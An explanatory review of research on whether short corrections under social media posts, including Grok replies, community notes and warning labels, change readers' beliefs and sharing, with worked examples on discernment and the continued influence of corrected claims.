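# Do brief AI corrections under social media posts change beliefs?

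## What a short correction is and whom it can reach

A short correction is a reply, note or label, at most a few sentences long, that appears with a social media post and marks a claim in it as false or misleading. Users have corrected each other this way since platforms first allowed replies, and since 2025 AI systems have also done so, publicly and on a large scale. Most of the evidence so far on whether short corrections change what readers believe and share comes from corrections written by people.

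Suppose a man posts on X (formerly Twitter) that leftover antibiotics cure the flu in a day. Another user replies, tagging X's chatbot, Grok, to ask whether this is true. A few minutes later, Grok publicly replies that flu is a viral infection and antibiotics act only on bacteria, so taking them will not shorten the illness and may cause side effects. Some of the people scrolling past read the post, and fewer open the replies. The man is the poster, the user who tagged Grok is the requester, and everyone else who reads the thread is an onlooker.

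Requests like this one are routine. According to the news site Indicator, "@grok is this true" was the most common message to the chatbot in its first six months on X. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, a rival assistant on X, between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025 and found that 8.7% touched on health and 38% on politics.

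### The forms a correction takes

| Form | Who writes it | Who triggers it | Where it appears | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User reply | Any user | The writer | In the thread under the post | Whenever someone notices and bothers |
| Automated reply | A program, from a script or with a language model | The program's operator, who sets a rule for spotting claims | In the thread | As soon as the program spots the claim |
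| AI reply on request | A language model | A user who tags it | In the thread, under the request | Minutes after the request |
| Community note | Volunteers and, on X, AI writers | The writer, often after users ask for a note | On the post itself | Often most of a day |
| Warning label | The platform, on the verdict of fact-checkers | The platform or its fact-checkers | On the post itself | After a professional review |

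Most of the delay before an AI reply comes from waiting for someone to ask for it. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok responded a median of 2.68 minutes after a request, but people who wanted a claim verified asked a median of 6.03 hours after the post went up. Community notes were slower still, with a median wait of 21 hours among posts in the sample that eventually got a note raters judged helpful.

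The correction's position matters at least as much. A note or label appears on the post itself, so anyone who sees the claim can also see the correction. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, also attaches its notes to reshares. An AI reply appears down the thread, and few people besides the requester typically read it.

Some community notes are not corrections. Meta's guide to the feature, *Community Notes*, allows up to 500 characters, requires a link to a source, and invites background information or "a tip" as well as rebuttals. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, reviewed Meta's notes around the November 2026 US midterms and found that some were not fact checks. Pooled platform data on "noted posts" therefore includes some posts whose notes don't call them false.

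### How a community note gets onto a post

Ordinary users see a community note only after other contributors have rated it, and a simple majority is not enough. X displays a note when enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful. The platform works out those points of view from how people have rated earlier notes, using a model that Wojcik and colleagues introduced in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the programme's original title. The model treats each rating as a sum:

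predicted rating = general mood + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The model estimates the positions as numbers, based on who tends to agree with whom. X places them on a single line, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains, so raters fall into two camps, one on each side of zero. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their positions is positive, and it accounts for the approval that a note gets from its own camp. The helpfulness term measures the approval that shared viewpoint cannot explain. In the core version of the model, which *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reproduces from open-source code, a note qualifies for display once that term reaches 0.40. Notes at −0.08 or below count as unhelpful, and those in between need more ratings.

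A hypothetical example shows how this differs from counting votes. Suppose a helpful rating scores 1 and an unhelpful one 0, the first two terms add up to 0.3 for everybody, and each rater sits at either +1 or −1. All 90 raters at +1 find Note A helpful, and none of the 10 raters at −1 do. A position of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.2 fit these ratings exactly (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for raters at +1, and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for those at −1). The note's helpfulness is too low for it to be shown, even though 90% of raters liked it. Note B is rated helpful by 90% of raters at +1 and 80% of those at −1, which gives it a position of 0.05 and a helpfulness of 0.55, so it is shown. This arithmetic ignores that the real model also pulls its estimates towards zero.

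In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to qualify, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the system at X. Many notes never qualify. Raters judged 18.8% of the 8,018 notes on the posts in Bobek and colleagues' sample helpful.

Corrections of partisan claims are the least likely to pass the rule. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement disputed it, and both human and AI writers submitted notes, but none passed. The notes that the public sees are therefore tilted towards corrections that both camps could accept, and good results for these notes may not carry over to corrections that nobody had to agree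 on. AI replies belong to the second group because no one rates them before they reach readers.

### What changed on the platforms in 2025 and 2026

Until 2025 the warning label was the standard official correction on large platforms. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, Glauser (2026) describes how companies such as Facebook and Twitter used algorithms to pick out suspect articles and hired outside fact-checkers to check them. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would drop those partnerships and adopt community notes. By September 2026 it had done so only in the United States. It was recruiting contributors in 16 Latin American countries but had not yet published notes there, and its fact-checking programme continued elsewhere. The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote under the new arrangement. YouTube and TikTok are testing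 their own note systems.

Grok began answering in X threads on 7 March 2025. Meta has followed cautiously. Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* describes a test that began on Threads in May 2026 and let users in Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Mexico, Argentina and Singapore tag Meta's chatbot and get a public answer. The Ukrainian article *Threads Users Can Now Chat with Meta AI in Their Direct Messages* (Sizov, 2026) reported that at the end of July Meta was still only testing the replies in a few markets.

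X then let AI write notes as well, admitting the first AI note writer on 2 September 2025. Indicator put the AI share of helpful notes at 11% that December and about 18% in early January. Miller and colleagues found that X's own Community Writer alone produced 52% of helpful notes in June 2026. People still rate the notes, but X has trained and tuned the Community Writer on past ratings to produce notes that raters will approve, and approval is only a proxy for accuracy.

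The two AI routes are now connected. In spring 2025 Bobek and colleagues found no sign that heavy tagging of Grok under a post led to more helpful notes on it. By June 2026 X was treating questions like "@grok is this true?" as a signal that a post might need a note, and passing such posts to AI note writers. The requester in the antibiotics thread would get a reply within minutes and might also unknowingly help prompt a note the next day.

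### Three audiences and three outcomes

A short correction puts the poster in a different position from the requester and onlookers, because it publicly contradicts something the poster said. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,854 accounts on X. Between them, these accounts had published 29,049 posts on which a note appeared and 28,886 matched posts whose notes were never displayed. The study compared how much the accounts posted in the four weeks before and after each note appeared, or before and after the equivalent moment for a matched post. Earlier studies had found that a note reduces reposting of the post it appears on. But the estimated change in how much users posted after a first correction was −0.1% (95% confidence interval −2.7% to +2.6%). A correction can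 evidently affect a post's audience without detectably changing how much the poster posts.

Some people who request a fact-check already doubt the claim, and others want to settle or win an argument. They are also an unusual group of users. According to the abstract for a University of Pittsburgh talk on the count of 1.67 million requests, people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republican than Democratic. If an answer changes the beliefs of people who asked for it, that is weak evidence about its effect on people who did not.

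Onlookers did not ask for the correction and usually have not committed themselves to the claim. They are the only one of the three groups that can grow very large, so the case for public correction depends mostly on them.

There are also three outcomes to measure. Belief is how accurate a person thinks the claim is, sharing intention is whether they say in a survey that they would share the post, and actual sharing is whether they share it on the platform. A correction can change one of these without changing the others. A reader may accept that antibiotics do nothing for flu and still share the post as a joke. Another may still believe the claim but not share the post, because sharing something with a visible correction on it looks foolish. Survey answers can also differ from actual sharing because no followers see them.

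Platform records show reposts and deletions but not beliefs, while surveys measure beliefs and intentions but not actual reposts. Reposts may therefore drop after a note without anyone having changed their mind, and a survey that finds a drop in belief does not establish that the false post would have spread less.

### The standard experiment, and what discernment means

Most findings about belief come from experiments with the same basic design. Researchers recruit participants online and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups see the same posts or headlines, some true and some false, but only one group sees corrections on the false ones. Participants then rate how accurate each item is, or how likely they would be to share it. Because the groups were assigned at random, any difference in average ratings beyond sampling noise is the effect of the corrections.

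Glauser describes a large 2023 study of warning labels led by Cameron Martel, a marketing scholar now at Johns Hopkins University. More than 14,000 Americans saw true and false headlines and answered questions about whether they believed them or would share them. Half of the participants saw warning labels on the false headlines.

Researchers have good reason to put the two questions to different people, because asking whether a headline is accurate makes people think about accuracy, and that alone can make them share differently from ordinary users. Glauser also reports a trial with 33 million Facebook users in which ads reminding people to consider accuracy, without correcting anything, cut misinformation sharing by 2.6% among those who had shared it before.

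The design puts participants in the position of an onlooker, with the large difference that the correction appears next to the claim from the start. On X, it may appear hours later, only after scrolling, or never. A survey effect is therefore best read as the effect on someone who sees the correction.

A fall in belief in false posts can also be misleading on its own, because people may have become more skeptical of all posts. Researchers therefore report discernment, which is the average belief in true posts minus the average belief in false ones. Discernment in sharing is calculated the same way. The invented example below has four posts, each rated from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), and only the antibiotics post carries a correction.

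| Post | No correction | Correction lowers belief in its target | Correction makes people doubt everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: hand-washing helps prevent colds | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| True: flu vaccines change from year to year | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| False: antibiotics cure the flu | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| False: the flu shot gives you the flu | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Average belief, true posts | 70 | 70 | 60 |
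| Average belief, false posts | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| **Discernment** | **30** | **40** | **30** |

Average belief in the false posts falls from 40 to 30 in both of the last two columns, so a study that measured only belief in false posts would show equal success in both. But discernment rises by ten points where the correction lowered belief in only the false posts, and does not change where readers became more suspicious in general and lowered their belief in good advice as much as in bad.

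Discernment is calculated from averages, so it can also hide changes that show up only in the ratings for each post. Suppose the correction lowered the antibiotics post's rating to 20, while the rating for the false flu-shot post, which carries no correction, rose from 30 to 40. The average for false posts would still be 30 and discernment would still be 40, even though belief in the flu-shot claim had risen.

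## How far short corrections by people move onlookers' beliefs

Emily Vraga of the University of Minnesota and Leticia Bode of Georgetown University ran many of the early experiments on onlookers. LSE's *Expert organizations can be effective in correcting health misinformation on social media* (2017), which describes one of these experiments, uses the term "observational correction" for people changing their own views after watching someone else being corrected.

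Bode and Vraga's experiment on the Zika virus had a typical set-up. In spring 2016, while the outbreak was still in the news, 136 American students read a simulated Facebook feed. One group saw a post blaming the outbreak on genetically modified mosquitoes, followed by two comments that called this false and linked to the fact-checking site Snopes and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A second group saw the same post and links, but the links appeared as "related stories" seemingly picked by Facebook's algorithm. A control group saw neither the claim nor a correction. Both groups that saw the claim and its correction believed the claim less than the control group did. On a seven-point scale, belief averaged 3.62 in the group that saw comments, 3.60 in the group that saw related stories and 4.07 in the control group. But each group had fewer than 50 students, so the true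 effect could be much smaller or larger.

Walter and colleagues later did a meta-analysis of 24 results on health corrections on social media, covering 6,086 people. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.55). If beliefs follow a bell curve, this means the average person who saw a correction believed the claim less strongly than about 66% of the people who didn't see one. Walter and colleagues could not rule out publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results and leave out null ones, which would inflate the average.

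By contrast, another meta-analysis, by Chan and Albarracín, found that attempts to debunk false claims about science do not succeed on average. It pooled a wider range of experiments, including ones on whether a belief survives after its basis is removed. Butler and colleagues dispute the null result, and Chan and Albarracín defend it in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). Because the pooled averages conflict, large single experiments on short replies are a better guide.

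### A larger test in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom

In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) tested 3,000 people in March 2021, 1,000 in each of three countries. Each participant saw nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19 from their own country. Three were true posts by health authorities, and six made claims that fact-checkers had found false.

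A third of the participants saw the posts without comments. For another third, four of the six false posts had a short comment from a user saying the claim was wrong. For the last third, the comment also had a link to a news organisation's fact check, with a preview showing the headline and the outlet's name. Participants rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 (not at all accurate) to 3 (very accurate), and rated how likely they would be to share the post on a similar scale.

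The table gives the change in the average rating of the corrected posts compared with the group that saw no comments. The starting levels are approximations, calculated by dividing each change by the percentage change that Altay and colleagues report.

| Country | Belief with no correction | Belief: comment | Belief: comment with link | Sharing: comment | Sharing: comment with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
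| United Kingdom | about 0.85 | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Brazil | about 1.45 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| India | about 1.5 | −0.08 | **−0.16** | −0.07 | **−0.17** |

These changes are small. The average rating would fall by 0.10 if one reader in ten lowered their rating by a single step, say from "somewhat accurate" to "not very accurate", and the other nine did not change theirs.

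Only the two results in bold are statistically significant, but the overall pattern looks more like a small real effect than like no effect. All 12 estimates are negative, though they are not independent, because the same people answered both questions and both correction groups share a control group. Two of the Brazilian estimates just missed the usual threshold of p = .05 (at .054 and .051), and three of the effects in Brazil are significant in a simpler statistical model that Altay and colleagues ran as a check.

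The effect in Altay and colleagues' study looks smaller than 0.40 standard deviations, since the sample in each country was large enough to reliably detect an effect of roughly half that size. Publication bias in the earlier work may explain part of the gap, and differences between the corrections may explain another part. Bode and Vraga's students saw two replies, each with a link to a respected source, about a virus unfamiliar to most of them, whereas Altay and colleagues used a single comment about a disease that had dominated the news for a year.

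The comments did not make readers suspicious of posts in general. Average belief in the true posts changed by 0.00 with plain comments and +0.04 with links, and belief in the two false posts without corrections changed by +0.04 and −0.06; none of these changes was significant. The small fall in belief in the corrected posts therefore made readers slightly better at telling true posts from false ones.

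### The same effect, measured more precisely

Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2025) sound much more positive about user corrections in *The Power of the Crowd*. They ran experiments with 6,621 people in the United Kingdom, Italy and Germany between July 2022 and February 2023, using 47 real posts on topics such as vaccines, climate change and 5G. Corrective comments significantly lowered belief in false posts, or people's intention to like or share them, in 25 of 29 tests.

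But the effect is close in size to what Altay and colleagues found in Brazil and India. The significant falls in belief ranged from 0.10 to 0.16 points on a four-point scale with the same answer options.

The main difference is precision. Altay and colleagues assigned each person to one condition for the whole survey, so their comparison was between different groups of people, some of whom believe more of what they read. Stöckel and colleagues randomised each post separately. The same person might see one post with a correction and the next without, which largely cancels out differences between credulous and sceptical participants. Their margins of error were about half as wide. (The book's figure of more than 170,000 observations is so high because each person answered three questions about each of nine posts.)

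"Small and often not significant" and "consistently effective" thus describe roughly the same result. A short reply from a stranger lowers average belief in a false post by about a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, at least among people who see the reply.

Both studies also put the accuracy and sharing questions to the same people, so their sharing results deserve less weight than their belief results.

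### What in the wording matters

Few features of a correction's wording change its effect, but several of Bode and Vraga's early results suggested that a correction needs a respected source. Vraga and Bode found that replies about the causes of Zika worked only if they provided a source, on both Facebook and Twitter. In *Using Expert Sources to Correct Health Misinformation in Social Media* (Vraga and Bode, 2018), one reply from another user did not reduce false beliefs, but one from the CDC did. Tang, Burston and colleagues also found that a user's correction of a false claim about the HPV vaccine did not make beliefs more accurate, although their comparison group had never seen the claim, which is a harder test.

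The larger experiments do not support this for links. Across all three countries, Altay and colleagues estimated that adding a link lowered belief by a further 0.05 points and sharing intention by 0.03, but neither difference was significant. Participants could not click on the links, but they could read the fact check's headline and see who had published it. Stöckel and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for links. Some of the comments they tested gave no reason and just called the post a lie.

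These results may be compatible, because two kinds of correction can have nearly the same effect even when only one is statistically significant. To show that sources matter, a study has to compare corrections with and without them directly, and the larger studies that did so found little difference.

Who replies may also matter less than whose name is on the evidence. Vraga and Bode (2021), in *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively*, showed 1,596 Americans a simulated feed in May 2020. In some versions, a graphic from the World Health Organization (WHO) debunked the idea that a hot bath prevents COVID-19. The graphic worked about equally well whether the WHO or an anonymous user posted it, but it had the WHO's name on it in both cases. The meta-analysis by Walter and colleagues did find larger effects for experts than for other correctors, but that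 comparison is between separate studies, which may differ in other ways too.

The tone of corrections made no detectable difference to onlookers' beliefs in Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020), *Do the right thing*. They showed 610 people a meme claiming that pasteurisation destroys the nutrients in milk. Two replies corrected the claim in one of three tones: neutral, sympathetic to the confusion, or insulting to the poster. All three versions lowered belief in the claim by similar amounts. The second reply also mentioned that pasteurisation protects people from bacteria, and readers became less likely to think raw milk was safe, which the meme had not claimed. One drawback of the insults was that they made the original post seem less civil too. The experiment tested only onlookers, and a poster may well react differently to being insulted.

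Stöckel and colleagues found that corrections with more support were not reliably more effective. In the United Kingdom, they raised the number of likes on a corrective comment from a handful to more than 100. In Italy and Germany, they showed several corrective comments instead of one. On a real platform, likes may still help by moving a comment up the thread, where more people see it.

Stöckel and colleagues conclude that readers treat a correction as a warning signal and process it superficially. If readers were weighing evidence, a link should make a correction more effective, and people who do well on tests of careful reasoning should respond more. If they were following the crowd, likes should make it more effective, and people who say others easily influence them should respond more. Neither pattern appeared consistently. The researchers suggest that the correction works largely because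 it comes last, casting doubt on a claim the reader has just taken in. They infer this from the lack of consistent differences, and the experiments did not test the mechanism directly.

Data on memory fit this account. In an experiment with university students (Vraga and Bode, *Correcting What's True*), only 41% could say immediately afterwards whether the replies under a story had called it true or false, but the replies still changed the group's average belief.

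### Who responds

People's views on a topic affect how much they believe a false post more than how far a correction moves them. Stöckel and colleagues asked participants for their views on vaccines, 5G and other subjects before showing them posts. Participants whose views matched a false post were more likely to believe it, but corrections lowered their belief about as much as other participants' in every condition except one. Hostility to experts made no consistent difference. Altay and colleagues likewise found no difference by belief in conspiracy theories or by trust in the news or social media.

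These are averages, and a correction may change the beliefs of people with very strong opinions less. Stöckel and colleagues would not expect strangers' corrections to change the mind of a committed opponent of vaccines.

There is some evidence that corrections change people's beliefs more when they believe a claim more strongly to begin with. In their experiment with the CDC, Vraga and Bode found that corrections were more effective among participants who started with more false beliefs. One possible reason is that these participants' beliefs had more room to change.

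### Wrong corrections of true posts

If readers treat a correction mainly as a signal to doubt, they should also respond to a wrong one. *Correcting What's True* tested this with two stories that people found about equally implausible. One was the true claim that a tick bite can make people allergic to red meat. The other was a claim the researchers classed as false, that fluoride in drinking water lowers intelligence. Two replies under each story called it either completely true or completely false, with links to Snopes and USA Today.

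Vraga and Bode found that participants believed a story less when replies called it false than when replies vouched for it. The difference was about the same for both stories, but part of it may come from the vouching replies raising belief rather than the corrections lowering it.

Stöckel and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using true posts without comments as the baseline. Where the effect was significant, comments that wrongly disputed a true post lowered belief in it by 0.07 to 0.17 points, similar to the drop for false posts. In Germany, the wrong comments also lowered belief in true posts that displayed the logo of a well-known news outlet.

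The consequences for discernment are easy to work out. Suppose that any correction, right or wrong, lowers belief in a post by *d* points. If a share *a* of false posts and a share *b* of true posts attract one, average belief falls by *d* × *a* for false posts and by *d* × *b* for true posts. Therefore:

change in discernment = *d* × (*a* − *b*)

Corrections improve discernment, the average gap in belief between true and false posts, only if false posts receive them more often than true posts do. Suppose a feed has 950 true posts and 50 false ones, and 40% of the false posts and 5% of the true posts receive a correction. If *d* is 0.12, discernment rises by 0.12 × (0.40 − 0.05), or about 0.04 points, even though most of the corrections are wrong (about 48, compared with 20 right ones).

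Nobody has good figures for *a* and *b* among ordinary users, and the limited evidence conflicts. Stöckel and colleagues cite research showing that comments on false news express disbelief more often than comments on true news, which suggests *a* is larger. But in their own survey of nearly 3,800 people in Germany, 42% of those most hostile to experts said they often wrote corrective comments in response to false information online, compared with 16% of those least hostile. If people who reject expert opinion write a disproportionate share of corrections, *b* may not be small.

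### Why warning labels do better

In surveys, warning labels have much larger effects than replies do. Glauser reports that labels in Martel and David Rand's large American study cut belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and sharing intentions by about 25%. The comments in Altay and colleagues' experiment cut belief by 1% to 11%.

Percentages from different studies are not strictly comparable, because they depend on the number a scale gives complete disbelief. Altay and colleagues scored it as 0. If they had scored the same answers from 1 to 4, the 6.9% fall in Brazil for comments with links would have been about 4%. Even so, a gap this wide needs an explanation, and three possible ones are how believable the claims were at the start, the authority of fact-checkers, and the label's prominence.

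#### Room to fall

A correction can lower belief only slightly when hardly anyone believes the claim, because ratings cannot drop below the bottom of the scale. Suppose a correction reduces average belief by 10%. On a scale from 0 to 3, that is a drop of 0.15 if the average starts at 1.5, but only 0.05 if it starts at 0.5. A survey with a few hundred people in each group could easily miss the smaller drop.

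The hot-bath experiment is an example of this floor effect within a single study. The WHO's graphic disputed two claims, that hot baths prevent COVID-19 and that they raise body temperature. Belief in the temperature claim fell by 0.26 to 0.46 points on a five-point scale, and part of the drop remained a week later. Belief in the prevention claim did not change significantly immediately after people saw the graphic. In the control group, 55.8% already thought the prevention claim was at least probably false, while only 17.5% thought so of the temperature claim. Vraga and Bode suspect that a floor effect explains part of the contrast. They also suggest that the prevention claim was more politically charged, and that people may have had reasons for believing it that were unrelated to body temperature.

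Altay and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their weak results in the United Kingdom, where participants barely believed the false posts to begin with. Their numbers partly support this. Comments with links cut belief by fairly similar proportions in all three countries (8.2% in the United Kingdom, 6.9% in Brazil and 10.8% in India), so the smaller absolute fall in the United Kingdom mostly reflects its lower starting point. But comments without links cut belief by only 1.2% in the United Kingdom, compared with 5.7% in Brazil and 5.0% in India. The lower starting point does not explain that difference, although chance might.

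The last column below uses the same arithmetic to test whether the floor explains the gap between replies and labels. It applies the 27.6% reduction from the label study to the starting levels in Altay and colleagues' experiment.

| Country | Starting belief (0–3) | Actual fall, comment with link | Fall if the comment had worked as well as a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | about 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
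| Brazil | about 1.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| India | about 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Even after allowing for low starting belief, the comments achieved between a quarter and two fifths of what labels would have. This calculation assumes that a correction removes the same proportion of belief at every level, which may not hold near the bottom of the scale, where some people may be clicking at random and no correction can change their answers. But average belief in Brazil and India was close to the middle of the scale, and the gap is just as wide there. Low starting belief explains why the British effect was so small in absolute terms, but it doesn't explain most of the advantage of labels.

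#### Authority

Labels carry the authority of professional fact-checkers, while a comment usually comes from a stranger. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence that this matters as mixed. It cites an experiment by Yaqub and colleagues in which labels from fact-checkers deterred sharing more than warnings from the news media, the public or AI did. But in Bode and Vraga's Zika experiment, corrections from Facebook's algorithm and from two strangers worked equally well when they supplied the same links, though the groups tested were very small.

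Labels also work on people who distrust fact-checkers, so authority can't be the whole explanation. *Fact-checking works* (2024), by Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation with an obvious interest in the answer, reports figures from Martel and Rand's study. Among people with low trust in fact-checkers, labels reduced belief in false headlines by 12.9% and intentions to share them by 16.7%. The effect on belief is less than half the overall average of 27.6%, so trust clearly makes a difference. But the effect is still larger than any that Altay and colleagues found for comments.

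The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports two explanations for this. People may believe a particular label while being sceptical of fact-checkers in general, or they may worry that sharing a labelled post would hurt their reputation. The second could explain why sharing fell more than belief in this group, whereas belief fell more than sharing in the sample as a whole.

#### Prominence

A label appears on the post itself and serves only as a warning, while a comment competes for attention with the post above it and often with other comments. The students in *Correcting What's True* mostly could not recall what the replies had said. If corrections work mainly as warning signals, more noticeable ones should have larger effects. That fits the larger effect of labels and the small effect of links, which add evidence to a comment without making it look much like an official warning.

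A prominent warning may also affect whether people share a post. According to Meta figures reported by Maldita.es, at least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who are about to share a post decide not to when they see that a fact-checker has rated it false. There was no control group, and some of those users might have backed out at any prompt that interrupted them.

None of these experiments randomly assigned the same posts to carry either a fact-checker's label or a user's reply, so prominence is the most plausible explanation but is not established. If prominence does explain the gap, surveys probably understate it, because Altay and colleagues and Stöckel and colleagues placed the corrective comment directly under the post, where participants could hardly avoid it. Many replies on a real platform are easier to miss.

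## Why a corrected claim can keep its influence

In most experiments on replies and labels, people rate a claim's accuracy within minutes of seeing the correction. They can rate the claim as false and still rely on it. Suppose the man in the antibiotics thread also wrote that he took some leftover pills and felt fine the next morning. An onlooker might accept Grok's reply that antibiotics do nothing for flu, and a little later credit the pills for the man's quick recovery.

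A false claim can still shape a person's reasoning after they have read and understood its correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. People may also keep relying on a claim because they missed the correction, didn't believe it or forgot it, so researchers need to ask more than one question to tell these cases apart.

| What happened to the onlooker | Do they know the claim was corrected? | Do they accept the correction? | What it is |
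|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolled past the reply | No | They never saw it | Non-exposure |
| Read the reply and thought it was wrong | Yes | No | Disbelief |
| Accepted the reply, then forgot it | Not any more | They did at the time | Forgetting |
| Remembers and accepts the reply, but still reasons from the claim | Yes | Yes | Continued influence |

Some of the apparent continued influence of a corrected claim comes from people who don't believe the correction, because many studies count any use of the claim by people who saw one. *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by O'Rear and Radvansky in which a story about a fictional minibus crash first said the passengers were elderly and then retracted that detail. More than 40% of the participants who remembered the correction did not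 believe it, and they used the false detail about as often as people who never got a correction.

### The warehouse fire

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert of the University of Michigan published the best-known demonstration in 1994. Participants read a series of short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. (Stories in such experiments usually have 10 to 15 statements, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect*.) An early message reported that someone had carelessly left cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. Other messages described explosions and thick smoke. Participants later read a correction stating that the closet had been empty before the fire.

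Participants then answered open questions, some about facts in the report and others about inferences, such as why the fire was so intense or why an insurer might refuse to pay. None of the questions mentioned paint or gas, and Johnson and Seifert counted how often the answers did. Participants who had read the correction still blamed the paint and gas more often than people whose report had never mentioned them. The rate was about the same whether the correction came right after the claim or several messages later.

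In another version, participants also read about evidence of arson, which gave them another explanation for the fire. They referred to the paint and gas much less than people who read only that the closet was empty.

Johnson and Seifert thought the paint and gas kept their influence because they explained the warehouse fire. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, they set out to test whether a discredited detail has more influence when it supplies a cause than when the story only mentions it. A more recent study, *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, found that the influence varied greatly between stories. Among people who read the warehouse story with a plain correction, 65% referred to the false information at least once and also acknowledged that it had been corrected. For a story about a van crash, 22% did both. Forgetting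 can't account for the 65%, because at most 12% of readers in any version of the warehouse story failed to recall the correction.

The 65% figure overstates the effect, though, because people can acknowledge a correction without accepting it, and a fire with explosions might make some people think of flammable materials whatever the report said.

Evidence on false allegations about people is also mixed. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) suggests that a retracted allegation may keep its influence only when it fits with everything else the reader knows about the person. Many false posts, such as fake quotations or wrong statistics, don't explain anything, so the warehouse fire example is a better guide to posts about cures, causes of death and reasons for an election result than to these.

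### How much influence is left on average

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove the effect of false information. The average remaining effect was small, a correlation of −0.05, and only just reached statistical significance (p = .045).

A correlation of that size corresponds to a gap of about 0.1 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a false claim and its correction would do worse than about 54% of the people who never saw the claim. With no leftover influence, the figure would be 50%. Even when the average effect is this small, the effect can be large for some stories, as the contrast between the fire and the van crash suggests.

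Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the false claim. They worked less well when the claim had come from a credible source, when people had seen it several times before the correction, and when the correction was delayed. An AI reply is at a disadvantage because it almost never comes from the poster and often arrives hours after the post. But people who first see the post after the reply has appeared can read both with hardly any delay.

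Newer syntheses don't replace this estimate. The disputed meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín pooled too many kinds of study to isolate the effect. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that debunking reduces misperceptions without eliminating them, and that it works best when it explains in detail why the claim is wrong. That advice seems to conflict with the experiments on user replies, in which adding a link made little difference and even bare denials worked. Much of the conflict disappears when people are tested later or asked to reason, and the proposed mechanisms may explain why.

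### Three mechanisms, and what each implies for a two-sentence reply

Johnson and Seifert's result with arson suggests that a correction can leave a gap in the reader's mental model. People who read a story build a chain of causes, here running from the paint and gas to an unusually fierce fire. The correction removes a link and puts nothing in its place. When asked why the fire was so fierce, readers must either admit they don't know or fall back on the only cause available, and many do the second. If this gap is the main problem, a two-sentence reply that only denies the claim will fall short immediately, even among readers who remember the reply perfectly. Adding a few words about the real cause should remove most of the claim's influence. Claims that explain nothing should also have little continued influence after a correction.

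People may also fail to recall the correction when they need it. Pillai, Brown-Schmidt and Fazio (2021), in *Does wording matter?*, describe a "schema-plus-tag" model of how people remember denials. In this model, someone who reads "they do not feel cold" first forms the idea "they feel cold" and then attaches a negative tag to it. The link between the two weakens over time. The topic still brings the claim to mind easily, but recalling the tag takes effort. If the model is right, a bare denial should work well at first and then lose its effect, and extra words would help only if they made the correction easier to remember.

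A third possible explanation is familiarity. People tend to rate statements they have seen before as truer, and a reply that restates a false claim exposes readers to it again. Once they forget where they saw the claim, it may feel true. If so, the effect of a reply that gives only the correct information should last longer than the effect of one that repeats the claim. The strongest version of this explanation predicts that corrections increase belief in the false claim, but experiments have mostly failed to find that.

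Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, tested these predictions with 720 Americans. Participants rated the accuracy of 24 true headlines and 24 false ones, such as "Virginia is the No. 1 recipient of federal dollars," on a four-point scale. They then saw three kinds of correction, each for a different set of false headlines. One repeated the false detail (Virginia) and marked it as false, another gave only the true detail (California), and the third showed both in turn. Participants rated the headlines again immediately, and once more after a week or a month.

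The table ranks the three kinds by how much people still believed the false headlines. A rank of 1 means the lowest belief, which is the best result.

| What the correction showed | Straight away | After a week | After a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detail only | Joint 1 | 2 | Joint 2 |
| True detail only | 3 | 3 | Joint 2 |
| False detail, then true detail | Joint 1 | 1 | 1 |

Corrections that repeated the false detail worked better at first than those that left it out, and were not detectably worse after a month, so familiarity did not do the harm that the theory predicts. But corrections showing only the false detail weakened the most over the month, as one would expect if people were forgetting the "false" tag. All three kinds still left belief lower than no correction did.

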